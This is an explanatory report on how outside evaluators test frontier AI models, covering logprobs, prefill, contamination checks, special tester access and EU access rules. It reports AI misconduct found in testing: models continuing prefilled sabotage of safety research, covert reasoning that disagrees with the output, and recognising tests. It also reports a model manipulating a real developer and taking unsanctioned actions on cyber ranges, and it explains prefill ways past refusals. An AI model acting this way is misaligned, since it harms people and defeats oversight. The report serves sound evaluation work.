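The highest-scoring letter may not be the answer the model would write, since an "A" may be the start of "A possible answer could be C". *My Answer is C* (2024) reports that the first-token answer and the written answer disagreed on 51.4% of questions for Llama2-7b-Chat. The choice of method can also reverse a ranking. *Look at the Text* (2024) reports that Llama2-7b-Chat beat Gemma-7b-Inst by 34.9% to 30.2% on MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects, when scored by first token, but lost by 43.1% to 50.8% when scored by written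 answer.

Prefill makes first-token probabilities more useful for scoring multiple-choice answers. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (Cappelletti, Poppi et al., 2025) tested eight open-weight models on 14 benchmarks, starting each answer with "Given the question and the possible options, my answer is:". This raised the share of MMLU questions on which Llama-3.1-8B's most likely first token was a valid letter from 9.5% to 99.3%. Accuracy, comparing only the letters, rose from 63.1% to 68.4%, while an instruction to answer only with one of the options raised it to just 63.7%. With the prefill, the probabilities were also a better guide to whether the answer was right.

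The prefill didn't always improve accuracy. Gemma-7B's fell from 77.5% to 64.3% on a benchmark of moral decisions. The models tested were also small ones that answer straight away, and first-token scoring is less useful for a model that does better when it reasons first.

### Finding test questions in the training data

A high benchmark score means little if the model was trained on the questions, and log-probabilities can help detect this. If the questions were listed in an arbitrary order, an evaluator can compute the log-probability of the whole question file in its published order and in 99 random orders. For a model that wasn't trained on the file, the published order has only a 1% chance of being the most probable of the 100. If it is the most probable, the model was probably trained on the file.

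This test requires logprobs for long texts that the evaluator supplies. Using prefill to score 100 versions of a 10,000-token file one token at a time would take a million requests. The test also misses leaks in which the questions were reworded or appeared in a different order.

An evaluator without logprobs can supply the first half of a question and check whether the model completes it word for word. This test detects only questions the model has memorised well enough to recite.

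### What prefill adds to a test

Some dangerous tasks are so long that a model rarely finishes them. If a task has four stages and the model has a 10% chance of passing each one, it completes the whole task once in 10,000 attempts. Measuring that rate with an error of 10% would again take about a million full runs. If the evaluator can start the model at the beginning of each stage, 3,600 runs per stage are enough, or 14,400 short runs in total. Setting up a later stage usually means preparing the files and writing a history of earlier actions in the model's name, which is full-turn prefill.

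The saving depends on the prepared starting points resembling those the model would reach by itself. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) points out that a test of this kind doesn't check that assumption. It also cites Højmark and colleagues, who found that estimates built from stages can understate how often a model completes the whole task.

Their own analysis shows how much the conclusion also depends on whether a failure erases the model's progress. In a 2024 test by Phuong and colleagues, two Gemini 1.0 models failed all ten runs at each of four stages. If the model must start over after a failure, these results support a completion risk of at most 1% for up to 185 attempts at a stage. That limit falls to 10 attempts if the model keeps its progress.

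Partial-turn prefill helps evaluators test whether a model that refuses a request could have answered it. The evaluator writes the opening of a compliant answer and checks whether the model's continuation is correct. Without prefill, the evaluator has to find a prompt that gets past the refusal, and a poor result may only mean that they didn't find one. Charnock and colleagues similarly argue that the results of black-box tests in general depend on which elicitation techniques the evaluator uses.

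Evaluators can also use prefill to run misalignment-continuation tests, in which the history shows the model already taking harmful actions and the evaluator observes whether it continues. Waiting for the model to start such actions by itself could take millions of runs.

### Whether prefilled behaviour counts

Prefill tests may elicit behavior that never occurs in use. A model that continues an act of sabotage begun in a prefill might never start one itself, and customers who can't prefill can't put it in that position.

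Prefill can give convincing evidence of what a model is able to do. If the model gives correct instructions after a neutral opening, it has the knowledge, and someone else may be able to get it through a jailbreak. The evaluator has to make sure that the prefilled text doesn't contain the difficult part of the answer. A failure is weaker evidence that the model lacks the ability, since it may have resisted the prefill or given a poor answer because the prefill was badly written.

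A continuation test provides only limited evidence of a model's inclinations, because it measures what the model does after misconduct has begun. The overall risk also depends on how often misconduct begins. Log-probabilities could help evaluators estimate that frequency, at least for short openings. Otherwise, evaluators can report only how the model behaves once misconduct has begun.

A newer objection is that the model may notice the inserted text. Wang and colleagues asked models to choose between harmless options, such as indie games and blockbuster games, and kept the questions on which each model had a stable preference. They then inserted text arguing for the other option. When asked afterwards, Claude Opus 4.5 identified between 9% and 35% of these insertions, depending on where they appeared, and never mistook its own text for an insertion. With stronger prompting, it detected 95%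 of insertions into its reasoning.

Models also returned to their own preference without saying that the inserted text wasn't theirs. When its reasoning was altered, Opus 4.5 returned to its own preference or hedged in 48.6% of cases. This figure includes cases where it later identified the insertion. A model that abandons a prefilled act of sabotage in this way could look safer than it is.

In misalignment-continuation tests, Opus 4.5 disowned the earlier messages in 88% of transcripts. That figure is harder to interpret because the researchers had no genuine examples of the model misbehaving for comparison. The model may disown anything harmful. In some other transcripts, the testing software had left hidden formatting tags in the messages, and Opus 4.5 cited them as a clue.

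Evaluators can still use prefill. Models asked only to continue a conversation almost never remarked on a replaced message, though they could still resist it silently. Wang and colleagues advise evaluators to make prefills more realistic and to report detection and resistance separately. A change in writing style mainly affects detection, while a conflict with the model's preferences mainly affects resistance.

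### What logit bias adds

An evaluator can use logit bias to ban words that typically open a refusal, or to make a model choose between fixed labels, but both uses have better alternatives. Prefill is more direct than banning words, because the model can still refuse in many other words and the ban also applies to the rest of the answer. For labels, adding an equal bias to each letter gives the same ranking as ordinary first-token scoring, with the same error of counting an "A" that would have started a sentence as a choice of label A.

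Evaluators could once also use logit bias to bring hidden tokens into the list of logprobs, until OpenAI closed that route in 2024.

Evaluators don't seem to ask for logit bias much any more. Charnock and colleagues don't list it among the kinds of access evaluators could receive, though someone with full control over sampling can add a bias themselves. The forecasting, tail-risk and prefill studies described here don't use it.

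### The substitutes and their errors

Evaluators without logprobs mostly repeat the question, restrict the answer with structured outputs or ask the model how confident it is. The table compares these methods on two tasks. The first is to measure how often a model picks a label that it picks 70% of the time, with a typical error of 5 percentage points. The second is to measure the probability of the 1-in-10,000 behaviour, with a relative error of 10%.

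| Method | Requests for the 70% label | Requests for the rare behaviour | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logprobs | 1 | 1, if it is a single token on the list | Tokens outside the top k |
| Repeated sampling | 84 | About 1 million | Chance |
| Structured outputs with repeated sampling | 84 | About 1 million, if the format allows the behaviour | Answers that the format excludes |
| Stated confidence | 1 | Not suitable | Wording of the question |

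Repeated sampling is the most dependable substitute for log-probabilities, because its error is known and shrinks as the evaluator collects more answers. The cost is often acceptable for common behaviours.

Structured outputs make answers easier to count but can distort them. In the example with tokens A, B and C, a format that allows only B and C would produce B 73% of the time, even though A was the most likely token without that restriction. In a safety test, the format might exclude a refusal in the same way.

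A model's stated confidence is easy to obtain, but evaluators don't know how accurate it is until they check it against correct answers, and Scale AI found that it can change with the wording of the request. It is also a poor way to find rare misconduct, since a model's account of how often it misbehaves may be inaccurate or dishonest.

Evaluators usually have to run agent tests repeatedly, even with logprobs. Success depends on many actions and on how the environment responds, so there is no single string to score. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) used ten runs on each of 500 tasks and recommends reporting both how often at least one of several attempts succeeds and how often all of them do. These rates can differ greatly. An agent with a 30% chance of success per run will succeed at least once in ten runs 97% of the time, but in all ten only about six times in a million.

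## Special access for government and independent testers

Evaluators can't use the public APIs of closed models for most of the methods that combine prefill with log-probabilities. But providers give some testers access that customers don't get, such as access to a model before its release, the full text of its reasoning, or a version with fewer safeguards. The main recipients are two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and a few independent groups such as METR and Apollo Research. Providers agree on terms with each tester separately, so two testers of the same model can get different access.

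### The UK institute's test of Claude Mythos 5

Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, AISI tested whether the model would sabotage AI safety research. Anthropic published the institute's summary in the model's system card. AISI worked with a checkpoint, a version of the model saved during training, and could read all of its reasoning, while customers see at most a summary.

The model played a research assistant inside an AI company. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, describe this as a high-stakes setting because a misaligned model there could undermine safety work. Mythos 5 never compromised the research when AISI just gave it research tasks. AISI then placed it in prepared sessions in which it appeared to have already started compromising the research. Mythos 5 actively continued 14% of the time, compared with 2% for Mythos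 Preview and 1% each for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8.

Anthropic had published results from a similar test in April, in the system card for Mythos Preview. The card didn't name the tester, but the tasks and measures match AISI's. The table combines the two sets of results. The last column shows how often the model's reasoning disagreed with its visible output, counting only cases where it continued the sabotage. AISI treats this disagreement as a sign of covert behaviour.

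| Model | Published | Version tested | Continued the sabotage | Reasoning and output disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | April | Not stated | 4% | 8% |
| Opus 4.6 | April | Not stated | 3% | 5% |
| Mythos Preview | April | Earlier checkpoint | 12% | 65% |
| Mythos Preview | April | Later checkpoint | 7% | Not stated |
| Mythos Preview | June | Released version | 2% | 68% |
| Opus 4.7 | June | Released version | 1% | 15% |
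| Opus 4.8 | June | Released version | 1% | 0% |
| Mythos 5 | June | Pre-release checkpoint | 14% | 69% |

In June, AISI calculated the last column only from sessions whose prepared part included reasoning. If Mythos 5 continued 14% of those sessions too, it covertly continued the sabotage in about 10% of them, compared with a little over 1% for Mythos Preview. The percentages for the two Opus models are less reliable because they rest on very few cases (in a test of 500 sessions, 1% would be five sessions).

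The June comparison was also uneven because AISI tested the released versions of the three older models but an unreleased version of Mythos 5. Mythos Preview's rate had fallen from 12% to 7% between two checkpoints, and to 2% in the released version, though AISI had changed its methods by then. The released Mythos 5 may therefore continue less often than 14% of the time, but AISI's summary gives no figure for it. After its Opus 4.6 tests, AISI confirmed that its conclusions appeared to hold for the final model.

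AISI is unsure what the result means for actual risk, because a model may never encounter such a session in real use. It also notes that all the models could tell the tests from real use when asked, and that they may act on that knowledge without mentioning it. It adds that the scenarios covered only a small part of research sabotage and no other kind of misbehaviour.

AISI's test could also have raised Mythos 5's rate if its synthetic sessions resembled Mythos 5's own work more than the other models'. In tests on recorded coding sessions, Anthropic found that a model is more likely to act destructively when it continues a session that it wrote itself. AISI's summary doesn't name the model that wrote the synthetic sessions.

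AISI still considers the increase noteworthy. A model might begin to misbehave while it is unsure what the user wants, or take small steps that grow into larger ones. In either case, a tendency to continue would prolong the damage. One misbehaving copy of a model might also spread the behaviour by writing text that other copies continue. AISI doesn't know whether models that continue sabotage are also more likely to start it.

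Anthropic said in April that it was disappointed by Mythos Preview's result but believed the weakness was fairly narrow. The higher rate for its next Mythos model suggests the company hadn't fixed the problem. Anthropic's own audit of Mythos 5 also found the model more susceptible to full-turn prefill than Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8.

### Which kind of prefill AISI used

AISI refers to a "prefilled trajectory" and to prefilled actions but doesn't specify whether the last action was complete. Full-turn prefill seems more likely, because an AI agent's session is mostly a series of complete actions, each followed by its result, and the model would normally start its next action afresh. In the April description, the context already contained reasoning or actions that compromised research, which also fits full-turn prefill.

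Anthropic confirms in the Mythos 5 card that partial-turn prefill is not generally available to external users of that model, so AISI would have needed special permission to use it.

Even with full-turn prefill, AISI probably did something customers couldn't, because some of its prepared sessions included reasoning. Anthropic encrypts the model's reasoning, so customers can't write it in the model's name. Either Anthropic gave AISI a way to insert reasoning, or AISI wrote it as ordinary text.

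An outsider could build a rough version of the test on Fable 5, the public version of the same model, by writing complete earlier actions and attributing them to the model. But without access to the model's full reasoning, they couldn't measure how often it disagreed with the output. Fable 5 also has classifiers designed to detect work on building frontier language models. If a simulated research task triggered them and the request went to an Opus model, the tester would be measuring the wrong model.

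### Log-probabilities through a private connection

Anthropic also gave AISI access to the probabilities of certain tokens in the model's output, a form of log-probabilities that it doesn't offer customers. The institute says its new methods for making tests realistic rely on this "non-public API access". This appears to be the only grant of log-probabilities that a provider or tester has publicly described, and there seems to be no public record of one for logit bias.

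The new methods address evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. In the April results, Mythos Preview mentioned the possibility of being tested in 12% of sessions without prepared sabotage. In June the rate was very low for every model, which AISI attributes mainly to the new methods. Mythos 5 never mentioned the possibility in sessions without prepared sabotage, and mentioned it in 1.3% of sessions with prepared sabotage.

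The methods did much less to stop models recognising the tests when asked. Shown a real session and a synthetic copy, Mythos 5 picked out the real one 84% of the time, compared with 78% for Opus 4.8, 72% for Mythos Preview and 60% for Opus 4.7. Guessing would give 50%. So although AISI made models mention the test less often, it can't be sure the models behaved as they would in real use.

AISI doesn't explain how it used the probabilities, but one likely use is to compare drafts of a scenario. Suppose a model is asked whether a session is a test, and it gives "yes" a probability of 90% for one draft and 80% for another. A single text answer would probably be "yes" both times. An evaluator counting text answers would need about 100 for each draft before the difference reached two standard errors. With token probabilities, one request per draft is enough if the model answers without reasoning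 first.

*Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure where such a score would be useful. A simulator model writes several versions of its next action, improves them using criticism from a copy of the model under test, and continues with the most realistic one. Combining this procedure with the paper's second technique made tests more realistic than using either alone. The team included researchers from AISI and Anthropic, so the paper may be the forthcoming research that AISI mentions in the Mythos 5 card.

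This kind of access would carry little risk of model extraction if it covered only a few fixed tokens. Against a large model, the 2024 attack needs logits for thousands of tokens on every prompt. Someone trying to copy the model would also learn little from the probabilities of "yes" and "no". Anthropic can therefore give testers useful log-probabilities without exposing much of the model.

The grant also suggests that missing software doesn't fully explain why customers don't get log-probabilities. AISI ran Mythos 5 at a high reasoning setting, so Anthropic evidently has the software to return at least some token probabilities from a reasoning model.

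### Helpful-only models and relaxed safeguards

Providers can give testers a model with fewer protections in two main ways. They can supply a helpful-only model, which lacks the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests, or they can supply the ordinary model with the classifiers around it switched off, in which case the model may still refuse. A helpful-only model is better for measuring what a model could do if misused. Switching off one classifier at a time helps testers find out which protection failed.

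In September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic both described giving this kind of access. OpenAI had given AISI helpful-only models and unreleased prototypes of its safeguards against biological misuse. It also let the institute have certain protections switched off and read the reasoning of OpenAI's safety monitor model. AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses. CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for the user, and found two new security flaws in it. OpenAI reported fixing them within one business day.

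Anthropic gave CAISI and AISI protected and unprotected versions of its models, along with its classifiers' scores for each request. An ordinary customer learns only whether a classifier blocked a request. The score lets a tester see how close the request was to the threshold for blocking, much as log-probabilities show how close a model came to giving another answer. Anthropic reported that it restructured its safeguards because of one of the weaknesses the testers found.

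Access without safeguards carries risks, as a later AISI test showed. Between July 25 and 28, 2026, the institute made 122 test runs with seven models on two cyber ranges, which are closed copies of company networks. The iTnews article *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that investigators found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs. Mythos 5, running without safety filters, tried to manipulate a real software developer.

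This incident supports providers' caution about who gets such versions and where they run them. But it isn't evidence that outside testers are more careless, because Anthropic's models also broke into outside systems during the company's own security tests that summer. The problem in both cases was containment. AISI has since published an account of building a more secure environment for dangerous tests. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), a study of the July incident, cites that account.

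In its September card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misaligned models to "low" from "very low", citing greater uncertainty after the disclosures about cybersecurity tests.

### Reasoning text and short deadlines

Before GPT-5's release in August 2025, OpenAI gave METR, a nonprofit that measures how well AI agents work on their own, the model's full reasoning for some of its answers and responded to a list of factual questions about its training. METR could therefore look for signs that GPT-5 was deliberately performing badly or hiding its aims, and METR wrote that this made it much more confident in its risk assessment. In return, METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the report before publication.

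Time has been a greater problem in tests of Anthropic's models. In September 2025, Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and AISI each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic reports that AISI tested Opus 4.6 for three working days. In that time the institute found no sabotage. It also found that Opus 4.6 refused safety research tasks in 26% of sessions, compared with 60% for Opus 4.5 and 62% for Sonnet 4.5.

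Apollo got its first checkpoint of Opus 4.6 on January 24, 12 days before the release, and a second on January 26. It saw no egregious misbehaviour in preliminary tests, but the model's outputs often included statements that it was being tested. Apollo decided that to learn much it would need substantial further experiments, which would take too long to design. It gave no formal assessment and stated that its testing should not count as evidence for or against the model's alignment.

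AISI probably managed with three days because it already had tests it could run on each new model. Apollo needed new ones. Short deadlines therefore favour repeating old tests and make it hard to follow up an unexpected result.

These are the main published grants, with the time allowed where it is known:

| Tester and model | Access beyond the public API | Time | What it made possible |
|---|---|---|---|
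| AISI, OpenAI's biological safeguards | Helpful-only models, prototypes, protections switched off | Months, from May 2025 | More than a dozen reports of weaknesses |
| CAISI and AISI, Anthropic's safeguards | Unprotected versions, classifier scores | Repeated tests | Reports that led to a redesign |
| METR, GPT-5 | Some full reasoning, background information | Not stated here | A check for deliberate underperformance |
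| Apollo and AISI, Sonnet 4.5 | Pre-release versions | Under a week each | Early alignment tests |
| AISI, Opus 4.6 | Early snapshot | Three working days | Sabotage and refusal tests |
| Apollo, Opus 4.6 | Two checkpoints | First arrived 12 days before release | Preliminary tests only |
| AISI, Mythos 5 | Checkpoint, full reasoning, some token probabilities | Not stated | The continuation test and more realistic scenarios |

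A provider can give testers more time by sharing an earlier checkpoint, but the results may not apply to the released model. Andon Labs, which has models run simulated vending-machine businesses, tested an earlier version of Mythos Preview and found it much more aggressive than Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic expected the final version to behave at least somewhat better, but wrote that it regretted being unable to give Andon access to check.

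An early version can also be more capable than the released one. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR received an early version of Mythos 5.2 that was better at AI research than the version Anthropic released. This matters less in a test of dangerous abilities, because the result is more likely to overstate the released model's risk than to understate it.

### Access for vetted customers

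Anthropic also gives some customers model versions with fewer safeguards, but for their own work rather than for testing. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that the two are the same underlying model, with safeguards lifted in some areas for Mythos. At first, only a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers could use Mythos 5, through a programme called Project Glasswing.

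The group has since grown. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), organisations working on cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos through two verification programmes. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Claude Enterprise customers outside the cyber programme can use the model indirectly through Claude Security, which scans their code for weaknesses.

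The difference matters most for restricted subjects. Fable 5.2 blocks high-risk security work, such as penetration testing, and most biology research. Opus 4.8 answers the blocked security requests, and Opus 5 answers the blocked biology requests. A security company that tests its clients' networks would often get answers from a weaker model when using Fable, but it can use the stronger model through Mythos.

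Vetting a customer doesn't restore the API controls that Anthropic has withdrawn. Mythos customers can get answers to more kinds of requests, but they have no documented access to prefill or log-probabilities. A researcher who passes verification still can't run most tests that need grey-box access.

For some tests, the public version is enough. Andon Labs tested Fable 5 in its vending-machine simulation and never triggered a switch to Opus 4.8, so its results describe the underlying model, which Mythos 5 also uses. Fable is also better for measuring what an ordinary user could get from the model, because that test has to include the safeguards. But a poor result from Fable on a restricted subject doesn't show that the underlying model lacks the ability.

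AISI's work on Mythos Preview shows why governments want direct access to restricted models. Anthropic never put the model on general sale, so few outsiders could check the company's claims about its hacking skills. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports continued improvement on security puzzles and significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks.

### The dispute over British access

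Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on September 1, 2026 without letting AISI test it first. According to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, this was the first time Anthropic had left AISI out of testing before a release, while similar US organisations got access. British officials feared a wider protectionist shift among US technology companies. The UK government said publicly that AISI still worked closely with Anthropic and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

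*Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) also reported that Anthropic had declined to submit the model. The company gave no public reason at first. On September 25, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that AISI wouldn't be able to test new models from either company, and that Anthropic had held back a second model within a month.

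The US government appears to have caused much of this. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* reports that Washington had asked companies to withhold their models from AISI, which led Anthropic to hold back Mythos 5.1. The administration reversed the request after lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister. The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models* dates the report of the reversal to October 11. By November, AISI was again testing models before release. Along with METR and Frontier Design, it tested Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 before they launched.

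If these reports are right, secrecy, misuse and staff costs don't explain why AISI lost access. The institute had handled earlier Claude models, and Anthropic resumed sharing within about two months. A foreign government tester's access depends on both the company's consent and the policy of the company's home country.

CAISI doesn't need a foreign government's approval, but it has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's. Former officials said the White House had recently asked CAISSI's staff to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear this could alter or mute its findings, while others think it could bring the center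 more influence and money.

Outsiders also can't easily judge the rules for the US centre's tests. The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August, but hadn't published it when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* appeared in September. The centre may have better access than AISI, but the public and other testers learn little from its work while it publishes nothing.

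### How well the providers' concerns justify the limits

Providers have good reasons to be careful with some kinds of access. If a helpful-only model leaked, anyone who obtained it could use its dangerous abilities without being refused. Transcripts can also be sensitive if they contain the full reasoning that people trying to copy the model want, or reveal what an unreleased product can do. Keeping a model on the provider's servers, restricting who can use it and recording requests reduces these risks, but also lets the provider watch the tests.

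Testers also have reasons to protect their material from the provider. If a company trained a model on transcripts from a test, the model might do well on that test without behaving better elsewhere. After its Opus 4.6 test, Andon Labs briefly shared its transcripts with Anthropic on condition that the company used them only to diagnose the behaviour found in the test.

These concerns justify some restrictions better than others. They are a strong reason to refuse an unknown tester a helpful-only model, but a much weaker reason to refuse an established tester the probabilities of a few tokens, which reveal little about the model's parameters. Partial-turn prefill is somewhere in between, because it can elicit harmful answers, but a tester with a helpful-only model can already get many of those.

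The pressure to release a model and the staff time needed to support each tester probably explain the short deadlines better than the risk of leaks or misuse does. A tester who can be trusted with a model for three days can usually be trusted with it for two weeks. A company might reasonably limit how many groups it supports before each release, but it then chooses who tests its products, and a group that hopes to be chosen again has a reason to avoid upsetting it.

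Publication terms can ease or worsen this dependence. METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish its GPT-5 report, whereas Apollo co-wrote and endorsed the paragraph in which Anthropic admitted that the Opus 4.6 testing was inconclusive. Anthropic also published AISI's unfavourable Mythos 5 result in the institute's own words. Anthropic could still deny the same tester access to its next model.

Providers could partly solve the timing problem with fairly little extra work by sharing an early checkpoint for several weeks, then letting the tester repeat only the most important tests on the final version. AISI's confirmation for Opus 4.6 suggests this is practical. A similar check on the released version of Mythos 5 would show whether its 14% continuation rate had fallen before customers began using it.

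## The EU Code of Practice and standards for evaluator access

When a tester's access depends on a private agreement, a provider can grant token probabilities for one model and refuse them for the next. EU rules now limit that freedom somewhat. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) commits signatories to giving outside evaluators adequate access, and its examples include logits and helpful-only models. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has also been able to demand access for its own evaluations, but neither measure gives ordinary customers new API features.

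### What signatories owe outside evaluators

The Code's safety and security chapter covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which in practice means the most capable ones. Before releasing such a model, a signatory must have qualified independent evaluators test it. The signatory can skip this step if it searched early and couldn't find anyone qualified, or if the model is at least about as safe as one already assessed.

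An appendix lists what evaluators should receive, including, "as appropriate", the model's activations, gradients, "logits (or other forms of raw model outputs)" and reasoning, along with the version with the fewest safeguards, such as a helpful-only model. The appendix doesn't name log-probabilities, but they are a form of raw output, and anyone with all the logits can calculate them.

The Code doesn't mention prefill or logit bias either. Its closest provision requires state-of-the-art elicitation that at least matches what the relevant attackers could do. A test of misuse through the public API for Opus 4.6, which doesn't accept prefill, could therefore leave it out, but a test of what a thief could do with stolen weights should include it.

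Much depends on the word "appropriate", which the glossary defines as "suitable and necessary" for assessing or reducing systemic risk. A provider could argue that logits aren't necessary because the evaluator can sample repeatedly instead. That argument is reasonable for common behaviours but not for very rare ones. A 1-in-10,000 behaviour requires a million answers to a single prompt, and collecting them in three days would mean averaging almost four a second, nonstop.

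The appendix also gives 20 business days as a suitable minimum for most tests. Published testing periods are usually shorter, according to *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a list miclchen compiled with the help of an AI model. METR's access to GPT-5, which began four weeks before release, was apparently the longest among recent models. The evaluator SecureBio had eight days with GPT-5.5 in April 2026. These cases don't prove that a company broke the Code, because the Code gives 20 days only as an example and many testing periods are unpublished.

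After release, signatories must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model, its reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards. This provision doesn't mention logits, but it does offer evaluators some protection:

- The company must publish its criteria for choosing evaluators.
- It can't train on their tests without permission.
- It can't retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules on user data, public safety and disclosure.
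- It normally can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days.

These terms are better than those METR accepted for GPT-5, when it needed OpenAI's approval for its report. But if a company doesn't choose a group again after a critical report, the group would find it hard to prove retaliation.

Signatories must also tell the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, what access they gave internal and outside testers. If a company's own team used logits and the outside evaluators had only text, the AI Office could ask why. The public sees at most a summary of these reports.

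### Who has signed, and what signing means

The Code is voluntary. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the Code is an adequate tool for showing compliance with the AI Act. However, following the Code isn't conclusive proof of compliance, and a company that doesn't sign must show compliance in another way.

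The signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, according to an extract from the Commission's list on the website AI for Less Suffering. Meta announced in July 2025 that it wouldn't sign, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have all removed features from their public APIs since the Code came out. The Code's rules on evaluators did not prevent this, because a company can give evaluators the required access through a separate connection.

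### What the Commission can demand

The Commission's own power to evaluate models comes from the AI Act, so it applies whether or not a company has signed the Code. Under *Article 92* of the Act, the AI Office can evaluate a model if the information it has requested from the provider isn't enough to judge compliance. It can also do so to investigate systemic risks across the EU, particularly after a warning from the Act's scientific panel. The article doesn't require the Office to test every new model.

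The Act mentions access through APIs and "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) is much more specific. Depending on the purpose of the evaluation, the European Commission can ask for the model's weights, the infrastructure that runs the model, and the ability to "inspect and modify the system state" while using the model. It can also ask for any access that the provider's own employees have.

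The regulation doesn't name log-probabilities, logit bias or prefill, but access to the weights would allow all three. Employee-level access could be enough for prefill on Opus 4.6, because Anthropic still uses prefill in its own audits.

Under two other provisions, the Commission can set a minimum speed and capacity for the connection, which matters when a test needs a million answers. It can also make the provider switch off logging so that the provider can't watch the test.

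The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that works on AI risk, welcomed the detailed list when the regulation was still a draft and expected it to reduce the risk of long legal disputes over what the Commission may demand. The final regulation took effect on August 10, 2026, according to the institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. A provider that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

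The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the work, but it must consider any contracts they have had with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months. This protects independence but could count against some of the most experienced testers, who got their experience by working with those providers.

### Three levels of access

The Code lists kinds of access without explaining when an evaluator needs each one. Charnock and colleagues try to fill this gap with three access levels. Each level includes everything in the one before it, and each corresponds to one of the standards in the Code's definition of "appropriate":

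| Level | Main additions to model access | Main additions to information | Time | Standard in the Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, black-box | Querying before release, checkpoints, helpful-only versions, full reasoning, classifiers on or off | System prompt, outline of training topics, details of safeguards | At least 20 business days | Best practice |
| AL2, grey-box | Log-probabilities, choice of sampling method, fine-tuning on the evaluator's data, classifier responses | Sampling settings, detailed evaluation methods | At least 20 business days | State of the art |
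| AL3, white-box | Full logits, activations and gradients, training with a custom objective | Breakdown of training data, full internal test reports | More than 20 business days | More innovative |

They suggest AL1 for minor updates and low-risk models, AL2 for models much more capable than earlier ones, and AL3 for very large jumps in ability or when the decision to release a model depends on the test. They think companies could offer AL2 now, using existing safeguards such as confidentiality agreements and access through an API.

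The match with the Code is the researchers' interpretation, and they acknowledge that others may interpret the Code differently. The Code's appendix lists logits, activations and gradients together, without indicating that logits are ordinary good practice and gradients are experimental. The researchers also relied on public information about what companies provide, so they may have missed private arrangements.

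Their main evidence that log-probabilities belong at AL2 is a 2023 guide to using them that OpenAI wrote for ordinary customers. On this reading, a feature that any customer could once buy counts as state-of-the-art access for selected testers. AISI's later access to some of Mythos 5's token probabilities is better evidence that a provider can offer them privately on a new model.

Tying the standard to what companies do also carries a risk. The Code defines best practice as the methods that providers accept as best. If providers all stop offering log-probabilities, they can more easily argue that an evaluator doesn't need them. The definition of "state of the art" gives some protection against this, because it includes the forefront of research as well as company practice.

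Charnock and colleagues also see log-probabilities as a partial remedy for short deadlines. But log-probabilities don't help evaluators design a new test, which was Apollo's problem with Opus 4.6.

### AEF-1 and the case for deeper access

Evaluators have their own standard, AEF-1, which Conrad Stosz and colleagues published in 2025 for the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of testing organisations. According to the summary of AEF-1 in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026), an evaluator needs at least open-ended access to query the model, and ideally access to its internals. The evaluator also needs enough computing power and time, and control over the methods and how the results are presented.

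AEF-1 therefore requires at least black-box access, which need not include log-probabilities. But it also requires enough access to assess the characteristic being tested, so a claim about very rare behaviour might require more access than one about common behaviour.

The standard can't force a provider to grant access. SecureBio, which helped write it, asks developers for model versions without safety filters or safety training. If it considers its access insufficient, it says so in its public report. This helps readers judge how far to trust the result, but it doesn't give SecureBio more access. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that evaluators agree on their access rights before a review begins, so that a developer can't restrict them after a worrying finding.

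Stephen Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that black-box access is insufficient for rigorous audits. Charnock and colleagues cite the Casper group's finding that black-box methods are unreliable for detecting backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that appear only after a certain trigger. Evaluators with access to activations and gradients can look for signs of such behaviour inside the model. Casper and colleagues also argue that a company can provide much of this access through a controlled API, without handing over the weights.

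Their argument supports giving evaluators more than log-probabilities, which may not help detect a backdoor if the evaluator never tries a prompt containing the trigger.

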